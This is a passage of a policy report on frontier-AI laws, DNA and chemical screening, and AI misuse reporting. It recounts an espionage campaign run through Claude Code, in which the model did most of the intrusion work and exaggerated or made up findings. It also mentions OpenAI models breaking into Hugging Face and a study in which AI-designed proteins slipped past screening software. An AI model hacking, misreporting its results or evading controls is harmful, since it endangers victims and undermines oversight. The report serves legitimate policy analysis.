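Six months later, at a hearing on 10 August about OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." A state official testified that the break-in had not met the threshold for a report under SB 53. Mission Local reported that Bonta had announced an investigation into the break-in, and that Wiener believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. His claim cannot be tested because SB 1047 never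 became law.

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### The dispute over pre-emption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. Congress can use pre-emption to replace state rules with national ones, or to remove state rules without replacing them.

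In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill at the end of the year, but failed.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", so that companies would not face "50 discordant State ones", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department was to list laws it considered too onerous and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. An executive order cannot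 repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that the law is invalid or persuade Congress to override it. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies build one model for the whole country and cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls a patchwork of state rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and cites the experience with other digital technologies. Another argument concerns security, because federal agencies know what foreign weapons programmes are looking for and a state's financial regulator does not. Some Democrats also prefer national rules. Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he did not regret opposing it because the federal level was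 the better place to regulate.

Opponents answer that the federal rules do not exist. Bonta warned against giving Congress exclusive authority because of its record of gridlock on data protection and AI. If Congress removed the state laws and then failed to agree on a replacement, developers would again be held only to voluntary promises. States can also test rules that Congress later copies or avoids, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see California's law as such a test.

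The argument that state laws create a patchwork is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. States have very different rules on chatbots for children or software that screens job applicants, but California and New York now require the same framework and the same transparency report. Complying with both adds a second incident-reporting deadline, a filing and a fee. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks and mentions similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The laws could still diverge, particularly once New York's new office starts making rules.

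Both states have also prepared for federal rules. They can let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least as strict, and California's SB 53 allows for the possibility that federal law will displace it. SB 53 also pre-empts any law on developers' management of catastrophic risk that a Californian city or county has adopted since the start of 2025.

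The dispute is mostly about what would replace the state laws. A national law that let officials test models and stop dangerous releases would give more protection than SB 53 does, even if it overrode SB 53. A national copy of SB 53 would make the rules uniform but could prevent any state from going further, which is why Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed using SB 53 as the federal standard.

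### The federal bills

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons and so already handles secret information about mass-casualty attacks. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and, if asked, hand over materials such as model weights. A developer that released a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

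That would be a much stronger power than CAISI's successor has now, but the bill would not require a licence. It would bar a release if the company refused to take part in the tests, but a company that took part could still go ahead after a bad result. The department would instead draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight, which Congress would have to enact.

The main House proposal of 2026, the Great American AI Act, relies on auditors. Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a draft on 4 June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page text would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. An audit can show whether a company follows its own procedures, which neither California nor New York has a routine way to check. But a model released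 just after one audit could be in use for almost six months before the next.

In exchange, the draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours despite Trahan's part in it, and a safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A temporary freeze is easier to defend than a permanent one, since the states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing more. But three years is long enough for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete to grow more than twentyfold, at the rate UK AISI measured in 2025.

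The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, followed in the House in July. Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the bill could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.

The reports of AI agents hacking outside companies that summer made the Senate more willing to consider blocking a model. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others), let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters). Supporters of federal rules usually describe this bargain, in which the states give up their laws and Washington accepts a power that no state has. Its value would depend on the threshold for calling a model unsafe. The draft bill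 by Anthropic that the press obtained a month later would set that threshold very high.

Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill. Their 2025 bill contains no clause overriding state law, which makes states more likely to accept it but companies less likely to support it.

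Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for a federal law on 7 October. They include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Londono replied two days later that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it pre-empted state law.

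By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of these proposals or the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills that followed late in the year.

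## Controlling access to DNA and dangerous chemicals

The American laws and bills described so far apply to the companies that build AI models. Governments can also control the materials attackers need, whichever model they used. A person who wants to make a virus from its published genetic code still needs the DNA, and most people would have to buy it.

Concern about the misuse of synthetic DNA predates AI chatbots. In 2002, scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and private companies began taking steps against misuse, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2006, a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not adequately vetted the purchase. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) cites that episode and calls synthesis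 the key chokepoint because it turns a sequence on a computer into physical genetic material.

### How a supplier screens an order

A customer orders DNA or RNA by sending a supplier a sequence of nucleotides, the molecule's chemical letters, and the supplier makes the molecule and ships it. Synthesis screening starts with software that compares the requested sequence with databases of sequences from regulated pathogens and flags any match as a "sequence of concern". A match does not prove bad intent. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* notes that legitimate research, such as vaccine development, often needs sequences from dangerous pathogens.

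Suppliers also have to check the customer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent American, British, industry and international standards and finds that they largely agree. Suppliers should verify every customer's identity. If the order contains a sequence of concern, they should also establish that the customer is a legitimate user with a legitimate use for it. A university laboratory that has published on influenza vaccines for years can usually show this with a few documents, but it should be much harder for a company founded last month with no website and a residential address.

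If the answers are unsatisfactory, the supplier should refuse the order and, where appropriate, report it to the police or another designated agency. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* describes a division of labour in which companies detect suspicious orders and the government investigates who is behind them. A supplier knows little about a customer beyond its own dealings with them, while the police can find out whether the same person has been buying equipment or is already under suspicion. One weakness of this arrangement is that a supplier that refuses an order loses the sale and may offend an honest customer.

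The last step is to keep records of orders, customers and screening results. An order that seemed harmless may look suspicious after an arrest or an unusual outbreak, and investigators can then use the records to trace who bought what. The new American policy requires suppliers to keep these records for at least eight years.

### Why voluntary screening leaves gaps

Many large DNA suppliers screen orders under a common protocol from their trade body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, but smaller ones are less consistent. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites data showing that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide (under 10%) have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without saying so, and the 69 probably account for much more than a tenth of sales, but an attacker needs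 only one supplier that screens poorly or not at all.

Competition discourages screening. A supplier that doesn't screen can charge less and deliver sooner, and it attracts customers whose orders would raise questions elsewhere. It also benefits if the screening other suppliers pay for prevents a disaster that would bring down the whole industry, which Zakaria and colleagues call a classic free-rider problem. They add that many suppliers in poorer countries do not oppose screening but have no rules to follow and little money for it. Researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported that their suppliers did little or no screening.

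Even suppliers that screen orders can fail to stop suspicious ones. Zakaria and colleagues cite an exercise in which a fictitious organisation without a laboratory placed orders that ought to have prompted questions. Of the 38 suppliers it approached, 36 shipped the material, including 12 of the 13 in the consortium. This result counts against self-regulation, because the consortium's members had publicly promised to check orders. It also suggests that a law requiring screening would achieve little unless someone tested how well suppliers did it.

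Existing law only partly controls the sale of dangerous DNA. More than 50 countries have export controls that in practice require suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences, but a supplier faces a penalty only if regulators discover that it exported such material without a licence. These rules usually do not cover sales within a country.

### Screening software and AI-designed proteins

In October 2025, researchers at Microsoft and partner organisations published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science*. The paper examined whether AI protein design tools could rewrite a hazardous protein so that screening software no longer recognised the DNA for it. This was a concern because the software looks for resemblance to known threats, and quite different sequences can produce proteins that behave alike in the body.

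The team used AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins on a computer and ran them through the screening software that suppliers use. The software missed thousands of them. In WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz said that, "to our concern," the rewritten sequences passed screening systems used worldwide.

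The researchers then worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec. An attacker can generate new designs at almost no cost, so some would still get through. But the designs were computer predictions, and nobody knows how the proteins would have performed in reality. An attacker would need a design that worked as well as evaded the software, and testing whether it worked would take laboratory skill. The study showed a fault in the software but did not measure how much easier an attack had become.

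The team also had to decide how much to publish, because other researchers needed the data to check the work but an attacker could use it too. Scientific journals normally expect authors to share such data openly. The team instead placed the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, which reviews who applicants are and why they want access before releasing anything.

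The repaired screening tools need regular updates as design tools improve. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a follow-up test of four repaired tools, which still performed differently on short orders, although upgrades helped the weaker ones. A law that required screening with today's list of sequences or today's software would soon be out of date.

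### American policy from 2024 to the new rules

In April 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework telling scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that met certain standards. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* sets out its two planned stages for screening. Suppliers would screen sequences of 200 nucleotides or more from 26 April 2025, and sequences of 50 or more from 13 October 2026.

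President Trump interrupted that timetable on 5 May 2025 with Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. It gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order was meant to strengthen enforcement and extend screening to research without federal funding, which accounts for an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens.

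The AI Action Plan of July 2025 repeated the demand. It recommended that all institutions with federal research funding use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and that the government enforce this rather than rely on suppliers' assurances. It also proposed a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, and asked CAISI to help evaluate AI models for biological risks. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* cites the plan as evidence that the administration considered screening a critical safeguard.

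The 90 days ended in early August 2025 with no new rules. For more than a year, the official web page for the 2024 framework carried a notice that agencies would revise or replace it. The order was meant to strengthen screening, but it left suppliers and universities unsure which standard applied.

The revised rules appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, as the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* gives the fullest account of the policy's strengths and limits. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must check its customers, send orders of 50 nucleotides or more to a NIST-verified screening service, and report flagged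 orders. The health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from the research-training company CITI Program.

The main advance is that the government will test whether screening works. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and run mock attacks on screening services and suppliers. Verified services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so reporting will no longer depend only on suppliers, which have a financial interest in keeping their customers.

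NSTM-6 also covers benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it. New machines must block any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines, so these can stay in use unchanged.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university. Because compliance affects federal payments, falsely claiming to comply can also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

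These penalties are serious for a university but do not affect a private buyer with no grant. Terrorists are unlikely to hold grants, so the policy directly binds the people least likely to attack. Its protection against everyone else depends on suppliers choosing to screen all their customers the same way. Many may find that simpler, but the policy does not require it, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to take part.

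*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an account of *Science*'s news coverage, reports that scientists welcomed the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder but criticised its exemption for orders shorter than 50 nucleotides.

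The requirements take full effect in October 2027, a year after Biden's framework would have introduced the same 50-nucleotide limit. The delay allowed for a better system of checks, though the administration could have kept to the old timetable while designing it.

### The bills to cover everyone

Only Congress can extend the screening duty to the whole American market. On 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would direct the Commerce Department to write binding screening rules for all suppliers that sell to American customers, backed by audits and mock attacks. Mehta and Hopkins describe it as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. A House bill, H.R. 10197, has similar aims, and an earlier one, the Nucleic Acid Standards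 for Biosecurity Act, focuses on technical standards at NIST.

The politics are unusually favourable to a screening law. Big American suppliers support one because it would impose the same costs on their cheaper rivals. In June 2026, researchers, technologists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). One of its signatories argues in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that buyers could easily get round state laws, such as California's proposed AB 1864, by ordering from another state. This objection to state-by-state regulation is stronger for DNA than for frontier models because DNA is easy to post between states.

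Neither of the two main bills had become law by mid-November 2026. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the bills and get the result passed early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the text.

### Europe and Britain

The European Commission proposed compulsory screening on 16 December 2025 as part of a European Biotech Act. The Commission argued that different or missing national rules raise companies' costs, put careful suppliers at a disadvantage and weaken prevention. According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, the proposal would also cover benchtop synthesizers and create a biosecurity advisory group to watch for new risks, including those from AI models used in biology.

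| | Measure | Who must screen | Penalty | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSTM-6 | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Buyers can lose funding for up to five years | Issued in November, full effect in October 2027 |
| EU | Biotech Act proposal | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue | Adoption expected in 2027 |
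| Britain | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, as compliance is voluntary | None | Ministers considering a law |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private and public suppliers | Offences for non-compliance | Stalled |

As written, the European plan is the strongest of these. Its maximum fine is a larger share of revenue than the 3% that the AI Act sets for developers of general-purpose models, and its rules apply whoever the customer is. But member states would enforce it, so its effect could vary between countries. The screening rules are also a small part of a law meant mainly to make European biotechnology more competitive. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the sector as trailing the United States and China in bringing products to market. A dispute over another part of the law could delay the screening rules, as in New Zealand, where a dispute over genetically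 modified organisms has held up a bill that includes screening.

The UK government was early to publish detailed guidance on synthetic DNA. Its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* is for everyone who sells or uses synthetic DNA in the country, and names AI among the technologies that may increase the risk of misuse. It recommends that suppliers check both sequences and customers, and also covers benchtop machines that make DNA. Suppliers are not legally required to follow it.

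In early 2026 the government gave little sign of going further. A member of the House of Lords asked for its view of a cost-benefit study of screening by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Lord Vallance, a minister, replied in February that officials had invited the centre to present its findings (Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026)). By August ministers were planning to regulate, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). One option was to amend existing law to require suppliers to verify that customers were legitimate and inform the authorities. That would make much of the guidance legally binding without an entirely new system.

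### Costs and leakage

Screening is cheap compared with the harm it is meant to prevent. One estimate puts the cost of checking customers' legitimacy at £0.95 per order for longer, gene-length DNA, and free software has cut the cost of checking sequences. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent, and they expect a similar result in the United States. The exact ratio is unreliable because it depends on the chance of an attack, which nobody can measure. But the costs are low enough that screening would be worthwhile even if that chance were quite small.

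Small suppliers may struggle to pay for specialist staff, while large ones can spread the cost over many orders. Mehta and Hopkins warn that rules could entrench the biggest companies. Esvelt expects NSTM-6 to create a great deal of work for universities' biosafety officers. False alarms also delay honest scientists, who may mind the delay more than the price.

Leakage to unregulated suppliers is harder to deal with, because a buyer refused by an American company that screens can order from a foreign one that doesn't. American rules would help somewhat, since foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the United States, which buys around 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think such rules could plausibly reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. But their estimate assumes rules for the whole American market, so NSTM-6, which is narrower, will reach fewer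 orders. China has no national screening policy, although the large Chinese supplier BGI belongs to the industry consortium and attests that it screens.

Zakaria and colleagues advise governments to help poorer countries adopt basic checks first. If rich countries insist on the most advanced methods from the start, suppliers elsewhere may not join. Basic checks would miss sophisticated AI-generated designs, but they would stop some of the careless or inexperienced buyers who now face none.

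Some attackers do not need to order DNA. A scientist at a state institute may already have live pathogens, and some of the researchers in Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure may have had them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which help against any epidemic.

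Even committed supporters of screening have become more cautious about it. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds such work, welcomed NSTM-6 as a big step. But Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that advances in DNA assembly and AI agents have already forced them to change their strategy, and that screening could one day become less robust than they had hoped. As far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines. They are starting a second programme on other points where a supplier could stop an attacker, including contract laboratories and sales of live pathogens.

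### Chemical weapons

Controls on chemicals are older and more international than those on DNA. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states and bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including those not yet invented. Its lists of specific chemicals determine what countries must declare and what inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's enforcement body, can routinely check. Many countries also require licences to export listed ingredients and equipment. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such inspectors. In 2025, President Trump proposed using AI to fill this gap.

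DNA suppliers can check the sequence in an order to see exactly what the buyer will get. Chemical suppliers have no close equivalent, because many ingredients of chemical weapons also go into ordinary products such as plastics and pesticides, and factories buy them by the tonne. A chemical supplier therefore has to judge whether an order is suspicious from the customer, the quantity and the combination of purchases.

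AI could make the lists less effective by generating new toxic molecules that aren't on them. The ban would still apply to these molecules, but a customs officer or supplier working from a list would have no reason to stop the ingredients. Updating the lists can take time even without AI. Member states agreed to add the Novichok nerve agents in 2019, the year after attackers used one in Salisbury, England.

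The OPCW began studying AI before most of the measures in this section appeared. It held a global conference with Morocco in Rabat in October 2024, and its scientific advisers set up a temporary working group that started in January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The group asked what AI has newly made possible and which signs might indicate misuse, according to OPCW slides (2026). One of its four subgroups dealt with predicting and producing chemicals. The others covered data handling and analysis, and simulation and training, so much of the work concerned how the OPCW itself could use AI.

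The group's 124-page final report is dated 3 March 2026, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*. The OPCW released it on 11 March and called it a "landmark". Scientific advisers can recommend better detection or new indicators, but only member states can change the treaty's requirements, and only national authorities can stop a sale.

The US Congress let the legal authority for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards expire on 28 July 2023 and had not restored it by January 2025. Under the programme, federal officials had inspected security at more than 3,000 sites that held dangerous chemicals and checked the names of people with access against a terrorist watch list. After it lapsed, companies could keep their guards and fences, but officials could no longer order a site to fix poor security or check whether a new employee was on the list.

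## Reporting and responding to actual misuse

Some attackers will get past both a model's safeguards and the controls on materials. Someone then has to notice, cut off the attackers' access, warn the victims, tell the authorities, work out who was responsible and decide how much to publish. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer does nearly all of this, because only the developer can see what users ask and what the model does. Police and cyber agencies can take over and use powers that a company lacks, such as arrest, but they usually depend on the company to tell them about the misuse. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machine, the developer can't see the misuse, so investigators have to start from the damage.

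### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented case is a spying operation that used Claude Code, an Anthropic product that lets the company's model write and run software. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

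- Mid-September 2025: One of Anthropic's automated monitoring systems raises an alarm, within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, and staff start an investigation.
- The next ten days: Anthropic closes accounts as it identifies them, notifies affected organisations and works with the authorities.
- 13 November: Anthropic publishes its report.
- 26 November: The House Homeland Security Committee asks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify.
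- 17 December: Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, testifies at the hearing.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking into it. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Graham told Congress that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one manager. But Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims.

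Anthropic afterwards improved the filters that look for cyberattacks and began building a system to spot automated attacks earlier.

### Doubts about the account

Security researchers outside Anthropic complained that they could not verify its account. The published report contains no technical indicators, such as the network addresses the attackers used, which other organisations could search for in their own records. In testimony printed in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Graham said that Anthropic had collected such indicators and taken steps to share them with partners, including other frontier developers. This helped the partners, but other companies still had no indicators to search for.

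The 80–90% figure is also less precise than it seems. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and did not explain what it counted as a unit of work. The figure may understate the human role, because a person who picks the target and decides when to break in could exercise most of the judgement while doing only a tenth of the work.

Sceptics also questioned how new the attack was. The group relied overwhelmingly on free, widely available hacking tools, and Graham acknowledged that the attack used no fundamentally new techniques. Michael Coates, a former Twitter security chief who now invests in cybersecurity firms, agreed at the hearing that the methods might not be novel, but thought this missed the point. He argued that AI is "collapsing the time, cost, and skill required to conduct cyber operations", which lets less capable groups attempt what only states could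 do before.

Intelligence agencies normally attribute attacks, and they can compare a company's evidence with intercepted messages and informants' reports. In this case, Anthropic made the attribution itself, in public. Graham gave three grounds for the company's high confidence: the network the attackers used to hide themselves, a choice of targets that matched known Chinese interests, and working hours that matched the Chinese workday, including lunch breaks and national holidays. The hours and holidays are weak evidence on their own because a careful impostor could copy them. The network evidence could be much stronger, but Anthropic has not published it.

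Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, because its report argues that defenders need models like Claude. But it had little to gain from inventing an attack on governments that its own product carried out. The intrusions are credible, but the percentage is best treated as a rough estimate.

### The reaction in Washington

In a letter to Amodei, the House Homeland Security Committee commended Anthropic for disclosing the attack, according to CyberScoop. The committee wrote that the case showed what a well-resourced state group could do with American AI "even when providers maintain strong safeguards" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025). Its account of the attack relies entirely on Anthropic's report and press coverage, so its statement that China was responsible does not independently confirm the company's finding.

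At the hearing, Josh Brecheen, a Republican subcommittee chairman, wanted federal agencies to share warnings faster with each other and with companies. He expected attackers to find other ways to get the technology if American developers improved their safeguards. Graham asked for government testing of models, stronger channels for sharing intelligence about misuse, and help getting good models to defenders.

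The cyber agencies had little visible role. Anthropic wrote that it had notified "relevant authorities" without naming any, and all four witnesses came from private companies. The committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, said that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main federal agency for protecting civilian networks, had lost hundreds of employees that year. He added that the administration had tried to dismiss the staff who work with companies. A developer reporting an attack in progress would need to reach those staff. Thompson hoped that the agency's officials would appear before the committee soon.

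### One incident under three sets of rules

Anthropic chose to publish, but newer rules make some reports compulsory. A hypothetical case shows how those rules differ. Suppose that at noon on Monday 1 February 2027, a large developer finds that a criminal used its model to attack a European power company. The model carried out the attack without human supervision and destroyed control equipment, and 60 people died in the resulting blackout. The developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice and sells the model in California and New York.

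| | Whom the developer must tell | Time limit | Deadline in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | 16 February |
| New York, RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from establishing the incident or having good reason to believe in it | Noon on 4 February |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days from learning of the model's involvement | 3 February |

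If the attack still threatens lives, both states also require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The European reporting deadline depends on the harm. Under the Code, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The first report must cover what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report with the root cause within 60 days of resolving the incident. California requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model.

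According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul proposed giving developers 15 days to report, as California does, and requiring a report only once an incident had definitely happened. Legislative leaders negotiated a 72-hour limit and a "reasonable belief" test instead. The test matters as much as the number of days because it determines when the time starts to run. If a developer's engineers had strong evidence of an incident on a Friday, New York's 72 hours would run out on Monday, while the developer could argue that California's 15 days had only just begun.

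Coates cited figures showing that attackers start mass exploitation of a known flaw within a median of five days, while organisations take a median of 32 days to repair flaws in devices at the edge of their networks. A report on the third day could still help other possible victims, while one on the fifteenth would probably be too late. But neither state law requires the office that receives the report to warn anybody.

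The American duties would not apply in this example if the criminal had supervised the model and approved each step, or if 40 people had died and the damage had stayed below $1 billion. In either case, the attack would fall outside the state definitions, but the European duty would still apply.

Neither state law would have required a report of the real 2025 campaign, even if both had been in force, because people approved the main steps and nobody has reported deaths or losses on that scale. The Code's five-day limit for serious breaches does seem to apply. The underlying EU duties had begun the month before, though the Commission could not yet enforce them. It is not clear from Anthropic's report whether the AI Office was among its "relevant authorities."

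### Bodies for sharing warnings

Banks and electricity companies have long had information sharing and analysis centres, where members warn each other about attacks. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed one for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Five months later Graham was still asking Congress for channels like those in other critical sectors, so developers evidently did not think they had them.

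Most arrangements for sharing information about misuse were private. The members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models, and Anthropic told Congress that it had threat-sharing agreements with other developers. Such arrangements are quick and let companies speak frankly, but they leave out developers that have not joined, and no official sees all the shared information unless a member passes it on.

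American companies that share data about cyber threats also rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects them from some lawsuits over that sharing. At the hearing, Shri Thanedar, a Democrat, warned that the Act would expire the following month and asked for a ten-year extension. Because the Act is about cyber threats, it might not protect a developer that warned a competitor about a customer asking for help with a biological virus, even if it were extended.

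The official channels are newer. In November 2025 the European Commission issued a form for reporting serious incidents that follows the Code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. California's emergency office must accept reports from the public as well as from developers, and New York's will do the same. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI Incidents Monitor and has a common reporting framework. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the EU is trying to align its monitoring with that framework. The monitor draws on news coverage, so it cannot count incidents that companies and governments have kept secret.

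### What the authorities miss

In July 2026, European politicians learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from OpenAI's blog, a clear sign that reporting had failed. In the 2025 campaign, some authorities knew within days, but the public, including organisations that might have been targeted next, learned of it only about two months later.

The definitions of a reportable incident leave out much of what a government would want to know. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a dangerous model, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell California until someone was hurt. New York uses the same wording. The EU's Code treats the theft itself as a serious breach, which the developer must report within five days. The EU rule is better because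 it gives officials a chance to act before the stolen model is used in an attack.

California's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition, which also covers weight thefts that cause property damage. Only one kind of incident in SB 53 requires no actual harm, and it concerns the model's behaviour rather than misuse by a person. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

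None of the three sets of rules covers near misses in much detail. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A company may have to revise its Model Report after a near miss, and it should include patterns of near misses when it reports a related serious incident, but it does not have to report a near miss separately. If a filter stops someone halfway through planning a chemical attack, the developer may well call the police, but none of the rules clearly requires it to.

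No single body sees incidents across companies. Anthropic said it could see only the use of Claude. If GTG-1002 was also using two other developers' models, each company would have held only part of the evidence. One of the biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved a move to other companies' models. Reported misuse has also grown in scale. A public catalogue of threat research lists 37 separate group labels for Anthropic's September 2026 report, compared with one for its November 2025 report.

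The state offices could assemble some of this information, since both may share reports with other agencies, including federal ones. But California's must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets and security before sharing them, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences will follow from a report. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and legislators may receive redacted copies, according to CalMatters (2025). California's first annual summary, with names removed and figures combined, is due on 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later, according to New York State Senate documents.

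### The case against reporting more

If companies reported every conversation that set off a filter, a small state office would receive more reports than it could read properly. A chatbot with 500 million weekly users would generate 5,000 reports a week if one user in 100,000 set off its weapons filter, and nearly all of them would be about students, novelists and biologists. The office could easily miss the one that mattered. Users would also have reason to object to a company sending their conversations to the government because of a filter's mistake.

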